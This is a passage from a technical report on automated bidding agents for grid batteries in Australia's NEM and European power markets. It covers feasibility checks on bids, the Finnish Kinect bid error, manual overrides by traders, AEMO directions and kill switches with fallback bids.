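A feasibility check adds up the energy that a bid would use. Discharging 100 MW for twelve five-minute intervals needs

100 × 12 × 5/60 = 100 MWh

If the battery holds only 60 MWh, the bid fails. That energy would last for seven intervals at full power and leave enough for 20 MW in the eighth. The check must calculate the stored energy after every interval, because a bid that sells 100 MWh before six and buys it back after seven balances over the evening, but the battery would run out before it could recharge. The check should also catch overcharging. With 60 MWh stored, the battery has room for another 140 MWh, which takes about 165 MWh from the grid if 85% of the energy reaches storage.

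A cap could allow 100 MW for just over seven intervals or 60 MW for all twelve. The better choice depends on prices, so the check should return the failed plan to the agent with the energy limit attached. Meanwhile, if the battery can deliver the part of the bid that covers the next few intervals, the check can send that part.

AEMO may not accept everything a battery offers. An owner with 60 MWh who offers 100 MW at $15,000/MWh all evening will probably sell little or nothing. A check that assumes full dispatch would reject this bid. A check that assumes dispatch only when the forecast price reaches the offer price would pass it, but might also pass a bid the battery can't deliver if the forecast is wrong. One compromise is to assume full dispatch for the next three five-minute intervals, which would use 25 MWh, and use forecast prices after that. This works only if the agent can rebid within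 15 minutes, so a company worried about losing its connection to AEMO should assume full dispatch for longer.

Reserves need a similar check. In the NEM, AEMO schedules energy and reserves together, so a battery may offer both if its bid correctly describes how one limits the other. The check should also warn when output nears the level at which the reserve becomes unavailable. In the Queensland case described earlier, 0.57 MW of excess output made 122 MW of reserve unusable. A 5 MW margin would have triggered a warning one interval earlier, when output was 252.27 MW against a limit of 255 MW.

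In Europe, companies often sell reserves in advance and trade energy separately, and the energy exchange has no record of what a battery's owner has committed elsewhere. If the owner of a 100 MW battery has sold 30 MW of upward reserve from four to eight, the check must limit energy sales for those hours to 70 MW and keep enough energy stored to supply the reserve. The check will miss any commitment that hasn't been entered in its list.

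Some batteries also reserve energy for contracts outside the market. Tesla's example is the Hornsdale battery's contract with the South Australian government. If 20 of the 60 MWh stored are reserved for such a contract, the check lets the agent sell only 40 MWh, or 24 minutes at full power. The check can't detect that someone entered the wrong reserve or forgot to update it for a new season. The battery's operator also needs a way to release the reserved energy when the contract requires it, or the check could block the use the energy was reserved for.

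### Sudden changes and too many rebids

Comparing each bid with the previous one can catch errors that pass the other checks. If a sign error changes 100 MW of discharge into 100 MW of charging, the volume is within limits and the battery may have room for the energy, but the bid has changed by 200 MW. This comparison misses gradual errors. An agent that lowers its price by $5 in every five-minute interval lowers it by $60 in an hour, so the check should also compare the bid with the one from an hour earlier.

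Large changes are normal for batteries, which may switch from charging to discharging every day. The check can let a large change through if the log records an event that explains it, such as an inverter fault or a sharp fall in the price forecast, and hold the rest for approval. Because a held bid soon becomes outdated, the company must decide in advance what happens if nobody responds before the deadline.

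A limit on the number of rebids catches loops, but it can't catch an isolated bad rebid. A loop can occur when a forecast hovers around the value that triggers a new plan, causing the agent to switch between two bids every few seconds.

Tesla proposes a market-wide limit of one automatic rebid per dispatch interval, with a person sending any later correction under category E. It opposes any other limit on frequency, arguing that frequent rebids make the market more efficient than bids that stay unchanged for days. Fluence warns against banning multiple rebids in one interval, because a participant may need them to correct an error or give AEMO the latest information.

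Suppose an agent sends its one rebid 20 seconds after 5.00 pm because of a new price, and half the battery's inverters trip at 5.02. Under Tesla's limit, a trader would have to notice the fault and rebid by hand before 5.05, or AEMO could schedule 100 MW from a battery that can supply only 50 MW. The limit would also give agents a reason to hold their one rebid until just before the deadline, when they have the latest data. Waiting would leave a person no time to correct the rebid and would conflict with the duty to rebid as soon as practicable.

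Exempting rebids that report a physical change would solve the problem with the inverters but would not remove the incentive to wait. Many rebids combine physical and commercial changes, so the exemption would need a precise definition. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by setting its own limit, such as three rebids per interval, and always allowing rebids that reduce availability.

### A thousandfold error in Finland

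A 2023 bid error in Finland shows what can happen when no check stops an impossible quantity. On 23 November, the Finnish grid operator announced in Fingrid's *A market participant on the electricity exchange has made an incorrect bid* (2023) that a company had oversold 5,787 MW for every hour of the next day. The company, Kinect Energy, had submitted the bid to Nord Pool's day-ahead auction. Finland was consuming about 11,000 MW at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023).

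The bid had no price limit and displaced nearly half of the other offers to sell, according to ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi*, an Estonian report citing the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. The Finnish price for 24 November fell to an average of −€203.40 per MWh, with ten hours at −€500, according to Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023). The Nordic average was €35.28.

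Kinect told the Energy Authority, Finland's regulator, that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset. It said a stand-in trader, unaware of the error, then submitted the bid to sell, although Kinect had intended to buy electricity that day. Kinect averted a shortage by buying back nearly all of the energy before delivery, but reportedly lost about €50 million.

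The published account doesn't mention a bidding agent. It doesn't explain exactly how the forecast error arose, so a spreadsheet or forecasting program may have contributed. The case therefore provides evidence about missing checks but little about the reliability of automated bidding. An agent given the same forecast could have made the same bid.

A volume limit set at the capacity of the plants Kinect traded for would have blocked the bid. The offer was close to the combined output of all Finland's wind farms, which peaked at a little under 6,000 MW that winter. A comparison with earlier bids should also have flagged the error, because the company had switched from buying to selling thousands of megawatts. Format and age checks would probably have missed it.

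A company can't rely on the exchange to catch its bidding mistakes. Nord Pool had told regulators in June 2023 that it compared submitted orders with those from previous trading days, according to a letter from NVE-RME, the Norwegian energy regulator. The erroneous bid in Finland still entered the price calculation. NVE-RME's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found that Nord Pool had not violated its obligations under the EU's market coupling rules, but the regulator asked it to keep strengthening its safeguards.

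The Energy Authority concluded that the bid gave false or misleading signals about supply and so breached REMIT. More than two years after the event, it proposed a penalty of €9.25 million, or 5.5% of Kinect Energy Sweden's 2023 turnover. ERR reported that this was the authority's first proposed penalty under REMIT. The Market Court decides whether to impose the penalty, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomen sähkömarkkinat sotkeneelle firmalle vaaditaan 9 miljoonan sakkoa*.

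Lithuania's regulator was much more lenient with the national grid operator, Litgrid, which mistakenly placed an exceptionally large sell order in 2022. NERC (2026) fined Litgrid €21,500, taking into account that the violation was short and that the company had informed the market and cooperated. Both regulators treated a mistaken order as a violation.

### Pre-trade controls in European financial rules

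EU financial rules list specific checks for companies that use algorithms to trade financial instruments, such as electricity futures. Article 15 of the relevant technical standard, which Britain has kept in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires:

- price collars, which block orders outside set prices, both for each order and over a specified period
- maximum values and volumes for orders
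- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on

A company may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the EU's financial markets regulator expects companies to apply these rules. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators reviewed companies' controls in 2024. Most companies had the controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

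ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A trader must not be able to override a hard block or get around it by splitting an order into smaller ones. Changing a hard block's limits requires a review involving risk management and compliance staff. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader can override it, preferably by an active step such as entering the order again.

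Hard blocks suit a battery's limits on maximum power and stored energy, because the battery cannot deliver a bid that exceeds them under any market conditions. A soft block suits the upper price limit better. In the shortage example, a trader could have approved the $15,000 offer in seconds, if one was on shift.

Limits must also cover the total of related orders. If an agent splits a 500 MW sale into ten orders of 50 MW, each order passes a 100 MW limit. ESMA expects companies to check both the original order and the running total of its parts. It also expects them to base their limits on data and count how often each check is triggered. A price limit is too tight if it blocks correct bids every week, and may be too loose if it has never been triggered.

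These detailed rules don't apply to most physical electricity trading. Article 5a of REMIT does, and it requires appropriate limits and the prevention of erroneous orders. In a webinar, Fingrid (2025) told companies that Article 5a also covers balancing markets, so a battery's automated bids to a grid operator need such controls too. Nord Pool (2024) advises checking bids against automatic thresholds and suggests further controls on forecasts, where Kinect's error began. A new edition of the exchange's guidance, *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), adds a section on erroneous orders.

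Battery companies can use the financial list as a starting point, but they need to add checks on stored energy and reserves. They should also be careful with the throttle in the NEM, because disabling an agent there leaves its standing bid in force.

### Keeping the checks separate from the agent

A check inside the agent's code can share the agent's faults. If a software update reverses the sign for charging and discharging, a check in the same update may accept the reversed sign. A separate program with its own settings and release schedule would still use the old convention and could detect the change. This program should also hold the only login that can send automated bids to the market, so that the agent can't bypass it.

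The check should use its own data where possible. For stored energy, it can count metered energy since the last full charge, though this count will rarely match the telemetry exactly. If telemetry shows 60 MWh and the meter count gives 55 MWh, the check should use 55 when testing a discharge and 60 when testing a charge. A wide gap should raise an alarm. The agent and the check both need market data from AEMO, so they can't be completely independent, but a second connection would protect against a fault in one feed.

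### Limits inside an optimiser and around a learning agent

An optimising agent considers only plans that meet the limits in its planning problem, such as the battery's storage capacity. A plan can still be impossible to carry out if the reading of stored energy or the battery model is wrong, so a separate check is useful.

The constraints that traders add in Fluence's Mosaic software can be hard or soft. A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, while a soft one usually adds a cost to the plan. If the optimiser adds a cost of $1,000 per MWh for using the 20 MWh reserved under a contract, it will keep that energy in reserve when the price is $300 per MWh but may sell it at $20,000. Contractual and legal limits therefore need hard constraints. These can leave the optimiser with no valid plan, for example if the battery holds 19 MWh when the minimum is 20, so the software needs a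 rule for that case.

The designers of a reinforcement learning agent can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks a limit, but a high enough price can outweigh the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on violations during training. In a common form, the program tries to

maximise expected profit, subject to expected violations ≤ a set limit

This controls the average but doesn't guarantee that every bid is valid. If 0.1% of bids still broke a limit, an agent that bids in all 105,120 dispatch intervals in a year would produce about 105 invalid bids. Many of them could fall on days of extreme prices, because training data contains few such days.

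A filter placed after the learning agent can enforce a limit on every bid. If the battery holds s MWh and must keep a minimum of m, the most it can discharge at constant power during the next five minutes is

min(100, 12 × (s − m)) MW

If a battery must keep at least 20 MWh stored, the filter lets the agent offer the full 100 MW when the battery has 60 MWh, but caps the offer at 36 MW when it has 23 MWh. The filter works only if the energy reading is correct. It also doesn't stop the agent from making poor choices, such as selling all the permitted energy an hour before the best price.

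Fluence claims, based on its own research, that opaque learning methods can't reliably enforce limits, but it cites no study and gives no violation rate. The claim is reasonable for a learned program used without a filter, because training alone rarely guarantees that a program will respect a limit in every situation. Adding a filter removes this weakness, at least for limits it can test one bid at a time.

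Warranty terms, one of Fluence's examples, can be harder to handle because they may limit use over a whole year. Suppose a warranty allows 365 full cycles a year. A filter can block the 366th, but if the agent has used all 365 by October, the battery will sit idle until January. A limit of one cycle a day would prevent this but would also block a profitable second cycle on a day of extreme prices. An optimiser can put a cost on each cycle and save some for later, though it still depends on a forecast for the rest of the year. Fluence's argument is therefore stronger about using a yearly allowance well than about enforcing the limit.

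ESMA notes that some trading companies already use reinforcement learning and other advanced AI to produce signals that conventional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. It asks these companies to consider the full range of those signals when they set their limits. For a 100 MW battery, that range runs from full charging to full discharging in any interval and includes bids that the agent never made in training.

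## When and how a person overrides the agent

A manual override replaces or restricts the agent's bid while the agent keeps running. It lets a trader act on information the agent lacks, or contain an error without losing the automatic updates a battery needs. A trader will see the need for an override sooner if the company supervises the agent closely.

### How closely to supervise

A company can have a person approve every bid, have a person approve only unusual bids, or set limits and let the agent bid within them while a person watches. The workload rules out approving every bid in a five-minute market. Ten batteries with 288 dispatch intervals a day give

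10 × 288 = 2,880

possible decisions, or one every 30 seconds. If each review took two minutes, the company would need four people reviewing bids at all times, and every bid would be two minutes out of date when it left.

If the automatic checks hold 1% of bids, a trader has about 29 to review a day, or one every 50 minutes on average. But held bids tend to arrive together. A sudden change in the price forecast can trip the same check on all ten batteries. If that happens three minutes before the deadline, the trader has 18 seconds for each bid. It helps if the trader can approve or reject all the bids held for the same reason at once.

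The right choice depends on how much time there is and what a delay would do:

| Situation | Supervision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ten NEM prices due by 12.30 pm; orders for a European day-ahead auction | Approve every bid | About one decision per battery per day, with hours to review it |
| NEM rebids that change prices | Approve exceptions | Most are routine, and a late one mainly costs the owner money |
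| NEM rebids that cut availability | Set limits and watch | Waiting for approval leaves a bid the battery can't meet |
| Continuous intraday trading in Europe | Set limits and watch | Another trader can take a good price within seconds |
| A new battery or a new software version | Approve exceptions, with tighter limits | Faults are more likely |
| An evening with extreme forecast prices | Approve exceptions, with fewer batteries per trader | Each interval can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars |

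People who monitor a system that usually works are poor at spotting its rare faults. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when dependable instruments contradicted it. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants without the aid.

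*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The review did not cover electricity traders, who have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, but a trader who runs ten batteries and answers the phone has competing tasks too. After approving hundreds of correct bids in a row, the trader could start approving them by reflex. One remedy is to have the trader write down, before the evening peak, how much energy each battery should hold at 7 pm and 8 pm, and then compare those figures with the agent's.

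An override also requires someone to be on duty. Fluence told the AER that every dispatchable unit has a team of human traders, with at least one on shift around the clock. In her WattClarity article, Ellise Janetzki of Overwatch Energy describes more varied arrangements, including on-call rosters and overseas control rooms that cover several markets at once. Neither source is neutral, since Fluence was arguing against regulation and Overwatch sells control-room services. But Janetzki's examples are specific, and they are hard to reconcile with Fluence's claim that someone is always on shift.

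### An evening when an override could have paid

South Australia had two bursts of extreme prices on 30 July 2024. Work on a power line was limiting imports from Victoria, and AEMO's forecasts assumed the limit would lift by 7 pm. Prices eased after the first burst, but the state's batteries kept selling. In WattClarity's *With the benefit of hindsight* (2024), independent consultant Allan O'Neil reports that they sold just under 160 MWh for around $82,000 between about 6.05 and 7.10 pm. The line work overran, and prices jumped again at 7.15 pm. O'Neil calculates that the same energy could then have earned up to $2.4 million.

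By 6.40 pm, AEMO was forecasting that the import limit would last until at least 7.35 pm, but its price forecast stayed near $300. A person who noticed this mismatch could have guessed that the price forecast was too low.

The $2.4 million overstates what such a person could have gained. The batteries were already down to about half full at 6.40 pm, and a little over a third full when the second burst began. Stopping sales at 6.40 would have saved roughly 60 of the 160 MWh, worth about $900,000 at $15,000 per MWh. The extra supply would also have lowered the price. O'Neil infers what the software was doing from public data, and some traders may have chosen to sell.

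### From noticing a problem to handing back control

Suppose the 100 MW battery from the earlier examples holds 100 MWh at 6.40 pm that evening, and its agent is selling at full power for $360. The trader notices that the import limit has changed but the price forecast hasn't.

The trader next works out what is wrong. If AEMO holds the bid the agent meant to send, the input data is fresh and the battery is following its targets, then the agent is working as designed and only its forecast is doubtful. In that case, the trader doesn't need to take over the whole battery.

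When diagnosis takes longer than a dispatch interval, the trader can contain the problem first, for example by pausing sales for ten minutes. At a price of $360, the pause costs little because the battery keeps the energy. At the current price cap, it would cost about $193,000 per interval, so the trader needs better evidence before stopping sales.

There are four kinds of override, from the narrowest to the broadest:

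| Action | Example | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change a preference | Aim to hold 80 MWh at 7.30 pm | Everything; it can miss the target if the price is good enough |
| Set a hard limit | No sales below $5,000 before 9 pm | Timing, quantity and reserves within the limit |
| Fix one bid | Offer 50 MW at $300 from 7 to 7.30 pm | All other intervals |
| Take over the unit | The trader writes every bid | Nothing |

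Fluence's Mosaic offers all these kinds of controls. A narrow action is usually better because the agent keeps adjusting the rest of the bid as the battery empties. Taking over the unit makes sense when the agent's logic or data can't be trusted, or when engineers are testing the plant.

A hard price limit fits best here. A preference might be too weak, since the agent could still sell at $360 now if it forecasts $300 later. A hard minimum of 80 MWh would protect the energy but also stop the battery from selling it at $12,500. With a price limit, the agent holds the energy and sells it automatically if the price jumps, provided that one of the day's ten fixed prices is above $5,000.

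The trader's override can be a good decision even if it loses money. If prices stay calm and the energy later sells for $100 instead of $300, the override costs $20,000. If the price reaches $12,500 for an hour, the override gains about $1.2 million. It is therefore worth making if the chance of such a spike is better than about one in 60, ignoring the battery's own effect on the price.

The trader then has to check AEMO's acknowledgement and the next dispatch target to confirm that the change reached the market. The agent sends a new rebid at 6.41 pm, which takes effect at 6.45 pm.

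The record must include the trader's name, the reason, the time the trader noticed the change and the time the override ends. The reason sent to AEMO for this rebid could be "Import limit from Victoria extended from 7 pm to at least 7.35 pm".

Handing control back to the agent is also a decision, so before lifting the limit, the trader should look at the bid the agent would send without it. If the battery still holds 60 MWh at 9 pm and the agent would sell it all at once for $90, the trader may want to wait or to correct the forecast first. After the handback, the trader checks that AEMO has accepted the agent's next bid. At a change of shift, the incoming trader should accept or cancel each active override by name.

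### Four faults that defeat an override

The simplest fault is that the agent replaces the trader's override with its own bid. AEMO uses the last valid bid, so if a trader sends a manual bid at 6.42 pm and the agent sends one at 6.44 pm, AEMO uses the agent's. Sending a manual bid through another system therefore isn't enough to keep an override in place. The agent has to read the override before it calculates each plan, and the pre-submission check should reject any automated bid that conflicts with it.

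An override can also stay in force after it is no longer needed, so every commercial override should have an end time, and the trader should be warned before it expires. Without the warning, a limit could lapse at 9 pm and the agent could sell 60 MWh at a poor price while everyone is watching another battery.

Conflicting orders are more likely in a company with separate trading and plant teams. Suppose a trader sets a minimum of 80 MWh for the evening, and a plant operator then sets a maximum of 50 MWh because some cells are running hot. No plan can meet both limits, so the software should either refuse the second order openly or apply a fixed ranking, with safety first, then AEMO's instructions, other legal duties, contracts and profit. If safety prevents the battery from following AEMO's instruction, the company has to tell AEMO at once. In a talk that WattClarity published, Matt Grover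 of Fluence advises companies to agree in advance who may make which decisions on a day of extreme prices.

The least visible fault is a plan still based on the old bid. For example, a trader might fix the bid from 6 to 7 pm so that the battery keeps its 100 MWh for a later price spike. If the planning software doesn't receive this change, its plan still shows the battery empty at 7 pm. It then declares no power available after that, and the battery can't sell during the spike. An override therefore has to trigger a new plan for every remaining interval, including the reserves.

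### Profit, safety and the law

A manual override in Australia's National Electricity Market results in a rebid, and the Australian Energy Regulator applies the same rules to it as to any other rebid. A trader could not give "I think prices will rise" as the reason, because that is not an event, but could cite an extended line outage. A trader who sees the outage notice at 6.40 pm but waits until 7.10 pm to withdraw capacity, when competitors can no longer react, risks an investigation.

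An offer that a trader fixes for two hours can end up exceeding what the battery is able to deliver as its charge falls. Automatic bids mostly avoid this risk because the agent reduces the offer as the battery empties. The automatic checks on stored energy should therefore apply to manual bids too.

Companies should treat overrides for profit differently from overrides for safety or compliance. Anyone on shift should be able to cut a battery's output because it is overheating, without making a financial case. The limit should then stay in force until a qualified person lifts it. A similar rule should apply to a bid that promises energy the battery doesn't have, because correcting it is a legal duty whatever it costs.

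An override made for profit needs more conditions. The company can restrict it to certain traders, cap the energy or money at risk, require an end time and review the result. The override must never loosen a safety or compliance limit.

The record should show whether the override was for a technical fault or a commercial decision. If a cooling fault halves a battery's output just before a price spike, the lost revenue doesn't reflect the trader's judgement. A clear label also guards against the worse mistake of giving AEMO a false reason. A trader who holds energy back for a better price but reports a technical fault has made this mistake, even if the withdrawal would have been lawful with the true reason.

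### When AEMO's instructions displace the plan

Sometimes the order to override comes from outside the company, because AEMO can direct a participant to act when the security or reliability of the grid requires it. Under AEMO's *Procedures for Issue of Directions and Clause 4.8.9 Instructions* (2024), AEMO's staff may first phone to ask what the unit can do, how soon and at what cost. They then phone the company's 24-hour contact, state that this is a direction, and give the quantity, the start time and either a period or "until further notice". The company must submit a bid whose maximum available capacity equals the directed quantity for the whole period.

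Software can't answer a call from the controllers at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Janetzki writes that AEMO's registration guidelines require people to be reachable at all hours for both trading and plant control. They have 15 minutes to respond to AEMO's controllers because AEMO has only 30 minutes to return the system to a secure state after a sudden failure.

Batteries began to receive a new kind of direction in late 2025. On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar can meet so much of a region's demand that too little is left for the large generators that keep the grid stable. AEMO calls this minimum system load. If the market doesn't respond enough, AEMO can direct units to keep demand up and, as a last resort, have rooftop solar curtailed, according to AEMC's *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026).

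AGL's 250 MW/250 MWh Torrens Island battery in South Australia was the first battery to receive such a direction. AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* lists three, on 11, 12 and 15 November 2025. Energy-Storage.news' *AGL’s Torrens Island BESS in South Australia hit by a second AEMO* (2026) reports another on 9 March 2026, from 7 am to 2 pm.

The published instruction was only to "remain synchronised and follow dispatch targets". In practice, the battery could not charge from 7.30 am to 3 pm on 11 November or from 7 am to 2.30 pm on 12 November. It missed the cheapest hour on both days, which cost it $5,354 and $3,876, according to Modo Energy's figures in Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025). Charging would have added demand when the grid had too little, but the likely purpose was to keep the battery empty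 so that it could absorb power later if demand fell too far.

A bidding agent given only prices would have worked against this direction by trying to charge in every interval. Midday power was cheap, and AEMO stated in its notice for 11 November that intervention pricing, which adjusts the market price during some interventions, did not apply. The company therefore has to enter the direction as a hard limit that overrides any commercial setting.

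The agent can't rely on AEMO's published notices to learn of a direction either. According to WattClarity's *More, about noisy MSL warnings for South Australia* (2025), the direction of 11 November took effect at 7.30 am, but AEMO published the notice at 7.44 am, nearly three dispatch intervals later. Under AEMO's procedures, the company is expected to act on the phone call, and the notice only serves as confirmation.

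Limits that enforce a direction also need a different rule on end times. They should last until AEMO cancels the direction, with an alarm at the expected end to prompt a check. On Christmas Day 2025, AEMO directed Neoen's Blyth Battery from 7 am and gave 3.30 pm as the expected end, but cancelled the direction from 4 pm. A limit set to expire at 3.30 pm would have let the agent return to the market half an hour too early.

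WattClarity's *About directions to Blyth Battery on Thursday 25th December 2025* (2025) interprets the bids from that day as a full cycle of override and handback. The auto-bidder ran until 2.30 am. From 2.35 to 7 am the battery offered its power at −$1,000, the lowest price allowed, to discharge before the expected surplus. The direction followed. After AEMO lifted it at 4 pm, there was a lag of about ten minutes, and the auto-bidder was back by 4.20 pm. The public bids don't prove which of them a person wrote. A gap of a few intervals is reasonable if someone used it to check the agent's next bid. However, AEMO announced the cancellation only two minutes ahead, so a company that wants a faster handback has to prepare that bid earlier.

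According to AEMO's notices, a company that follows a direction is not liable for damages unless it acts in bad faith. It may also get compensation, but payment isn't certain, and the company needs good records of what the agent would have done without the direction. For the two November days, compensation under the formula could have reached $37,895 and $28,091, several times what the battery lost, because the formula uses a high benchmark price instead of the actual one.

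Directions of this kind could become frequent or disappear. AEMO projects that South Australia could have anywhere from zero to 135 days at the most serious level of minimum load in 2031. The AEMC is considering setting the price at −$1,000 in such periods, which would pay batteries to charge. It is also considering a market for extra demand, in which batteries would offer to keep room free several hours ahead. An agent could handle either change through ordinary bids, with fewer phone calls. The AEMC plans to publish a draft decision by 3 December 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage investment at stake as Australia’s AEMC consults*.

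### Does intervention make money?

The best-documented examples of traders steering their agents come from Fluence's account of three days of high prices in June 2025. Fluence sells both the software and help with using it. In the talk on WattClarity, Grover looked at nine Victorian batteries and inferred human involvement from the same bidding patterns that Fluence cited to the AER.

On 12 June, most of the nine sold at full power when prices were around $10,000 and had run out of energy by the time prices reached the $17,500 cap. On 18 June, many held back early in the evening and then missed the peak, selling only about half of their available energy in the best 75 minutes. Grover suggests that traders remembered the earlier day and waited for a second spike that never came. On 26 June, many ran at lower power for longer and took about $9,000 instead of waiting for $15,000.

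If Grover is right, traders intervened on 18 June because they overreacted to a single experience, and the intervention cost money. But nobody has shown what the agents would have done on their own, and they could also have waited if their forecast was poor.

Grover also claims that the traders would mostly have been happy with 12 and 26 June, and that his company's algorithms "generally perform very well on peak days". These are a supplier's claims, and he gives no figures for how the algorithms performed without traders. His argument against judging batteries by perfect foresight is sounder. That means assuming a battery could have sold everything at $17,500, when its extra supply would have helped keep the price below that level.

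Other suppliers stress the limits of human traders. In Energy-Storage.news' *NEM-specific battery optimisers capture more revenue during AU$20,300/MWh NSW price spike*, Sahand Karimi of OptiGrid says that some price spikes leave "little time for human traders to respond". He sells an automated alternative, but the market's timing supports his claim. If the price jumps to the cap within one interval, a manual rebid can't take effect until the next. But the trader in the 6.40 pm example didn't need to be fast, because the limit was in place half an hour before the spike. People probably add more by preparing the agent for a risk its forecast leaves out than by trying to react faster than it does.

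In an independent comparison, Modo Energy sorted 34 NEM batteries into four bidding strategies. In two of the groups, the best earners captured two to three times as large a share of the available revenue as the worst, so something besides the choice of strategy clearly affects earnings. That could be human judgement, software, location, size or contracts, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

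A company can collect better evidence on its own batteries by letting the agent keep calculating bids during each override, without submitting them, and comparing the actual outcome with the estimated outcome of those bids. This is practical, since Jorn Baayen of PortfolioEnergy ran a deliberately naive bidding program alongside six operating batteries, according to WattClarity. The estimate will still be rough, because a different bid could have changed the price.

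It also takes many overrides to tell whether overriding makes money, because one rare price spike can outweigh many small losses. Suppose a trader makes the 6.40 pm decision on 30 evenings. On 29 of them, prices stay calm and each override loses $20,000, or $580,000 in total. On the other evening, the price spikes and the override gains $1.2 million. The trader makes $620,000 overall, despite losing money on 29 of the 30 evenings.

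## Stopping the agent without losing control of the battery

A company needs a kill switch for situations where it can no longer trust the agent's data or logic, because an override that leaves the agent running would be too weak. The switch stops the agent from sending bids and, where the market allows, withdraws its open orders. The battery still follows the market operator's targets or the trades already made, so the company also needs a fallback bid, prepared in advance, that takes effect when the agent stops or fails.

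### What remains after the agent stops

On a European exchange, a kill switch can cancel open orders but not completed trades. Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 10 MWh at 5 pm. Its agent has sold 60 MW for the quarter-hour from 7 pm, which is 15 MWh, and plans to buy the missing 5 MWh at 6 pm. It also has an open order to sell another 40 MW. The switch cancels that order, but the 15 MWh sale stands, and the agent will no longer buy the 5 MWh needed to deliver it.

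If the agent sold 5 MWh at €80 per MWh and a trader buys it back at €120 per MWh, the company loses €200. If nobody acts and the company has to pay an imbalance price of €1,000 per MWh, it loses €4,600. Another trader may accept one of the agent's orders just before the cancellation arrives, so the company should take its list of completed trades from the exchange, not from the agent.

Nord Pool describes a milder "suspend" function, which stops new activity but leaves unexecuted orders in the market. This can be less disruptive if the orders are still sound. If the agent has been working from a frozen forecast, all its open orders may be wrong, and cancelling them is safer.

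In the NEM, the agent leaves a standing bid behind. If the company stopped the agent because of a bad bid, that bad bid is now the one in force. Suppose a battery holds 120 MWh at 5 pm, and its standing bid offers 100 MW in every interval at a price the market accepts. Ignoring losses, the battery is empty after

120 MWh ÷ 100 MW = 1.2 hours = 72 minutes

The battery meets its targets until 6.10 pm and runs out two minutes into the next interval. AEMO keeps asking for 100 MW, and the battery misses every target until someone changes the bid or AEMO declares the unit non-conforming. With a standing bid to charge, the battery fills up instead. If it can store 200 MWh, it has room for another 80 MWh, which takes about 94 MWh from the grid at 85% efficiency. At 100 MW, it is full after 56 minutes.

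Some standing bids do less harm. If the agent's last bid offered 100 MW until six and nothing afterwards, the battery would sell 100 MWh and then stop. A company can make such bids the norm by requiring every bid to be deliverable until the end of the trading day, even if AEMO accepts all of it. This reduces flexibility somewhat, because the agent can't offer the same energy at a high price in several hours.

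When a trader presses the switch, the system must first block the agent's bids, because AEMO would use any later bid from the agent in place of the fallback. The system then sends the fallback bid, waits for AEMO's acknowledgement and checks the next dispatch target.

If a trader stops the agent at 5.02 pm and AEMO accepts a bid of zero before 5.05, the battery still discharges at 100 MW for three minutes and then ramps down over the next five. It sells about 9 MWh after the trader stops the agent. An emergency stop at the battery itself works faster, but it makes the battery miss its target without warning, so it should be reserved for dangers such as fire.

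### Three fallback bids

The simplest fallback is to declare zero availability for both charging and discharging. Another is a conservative fixed schedule, which offers a small quantity the battery can certainly deliver. A third is manual trading, in which a person writes each bid. The table applies all three to the battery with 120 MWh stored, and the last column assumes the price stays at the cap of $23,200 per MWh from 6 to 7 pm.

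| Fallback | Example bid | Main weakness | Revenue from 6 to 7 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero availability | Nothing in either direction | Removes 100 MW from the market | None |
| Conservative schedule | 40 MW at a low price from 6 to 8 pm, then nothing | Ignores later price changes | About $0.9 million |
| Manual trading | 100 MW from 6 to 7 pm, if the trader foresees the price | Needs a trained person and a working bid tool | Up to $2.3 million |

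Zero availability is the right choice when nobody knows how much energy the battery holds, since a healthy battery can always meet a target of zero. Bidding zero costs little on a calm day, because the owner can sell the energy later. The company still has to give a true reason for the rebid, such as "automated bidding stopped at 17:02 after battery telemetry froze". None of the AER's four category codes is specific to bidding software failures, so the company should settle the wording with its lawyers beforehand. Calling the failure a plant fault would be false if the battery works normally.

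The schedule in the table sells 80 MWh and leaves 40 MWh as a margin, so the battery can still deliver it even if it holds a third less energy than the display shows. But a schedule prepared at noon for a full battery may be impossible to deliver by five. A small program, separate from the agent, should therefore recalculate the fallback in every dispatch interval. The company must also include prices suitable for the fallback among the ten that it fixes the day before.

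A crashed bidding program probably isn't grounds for declaring a battery inflexible under the National Electricity Rules. Clause 3.8.19 requires a participant to declare a unit inflexible, and name a fixed output, when it expects abnormal plant conditions to stop the unit from following its dispatch instructions. The AER reads this as covering conditions inside the plant, with an exception for other laws and licences. The company should therefore build its schedule from ordinary prices and quantities. A ramp rate of zero wouldn't work either, because it needs a technical justification and would hold a discharging battery at 100 MW.

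Manual trading makes the best use of a person's knowledge, but the workload soon becomes too much. AFMA told the federal energy department that regular updates of a battery's charge and prices are "impractical to manage manually". One trader who updates ten batteries every half-hour has three minutes for each bid. This can work for an evening if each battery can deliver its bid for the full half-hour, which takes 50 MWh at full power.

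A sensible default is to submit the conservative schedule when the stored energy reading is reliable, and zero availability when it isn't. A trader can then take over the one or two batteries where a better bid is worth the effort.

### Reserves, contracts and directions

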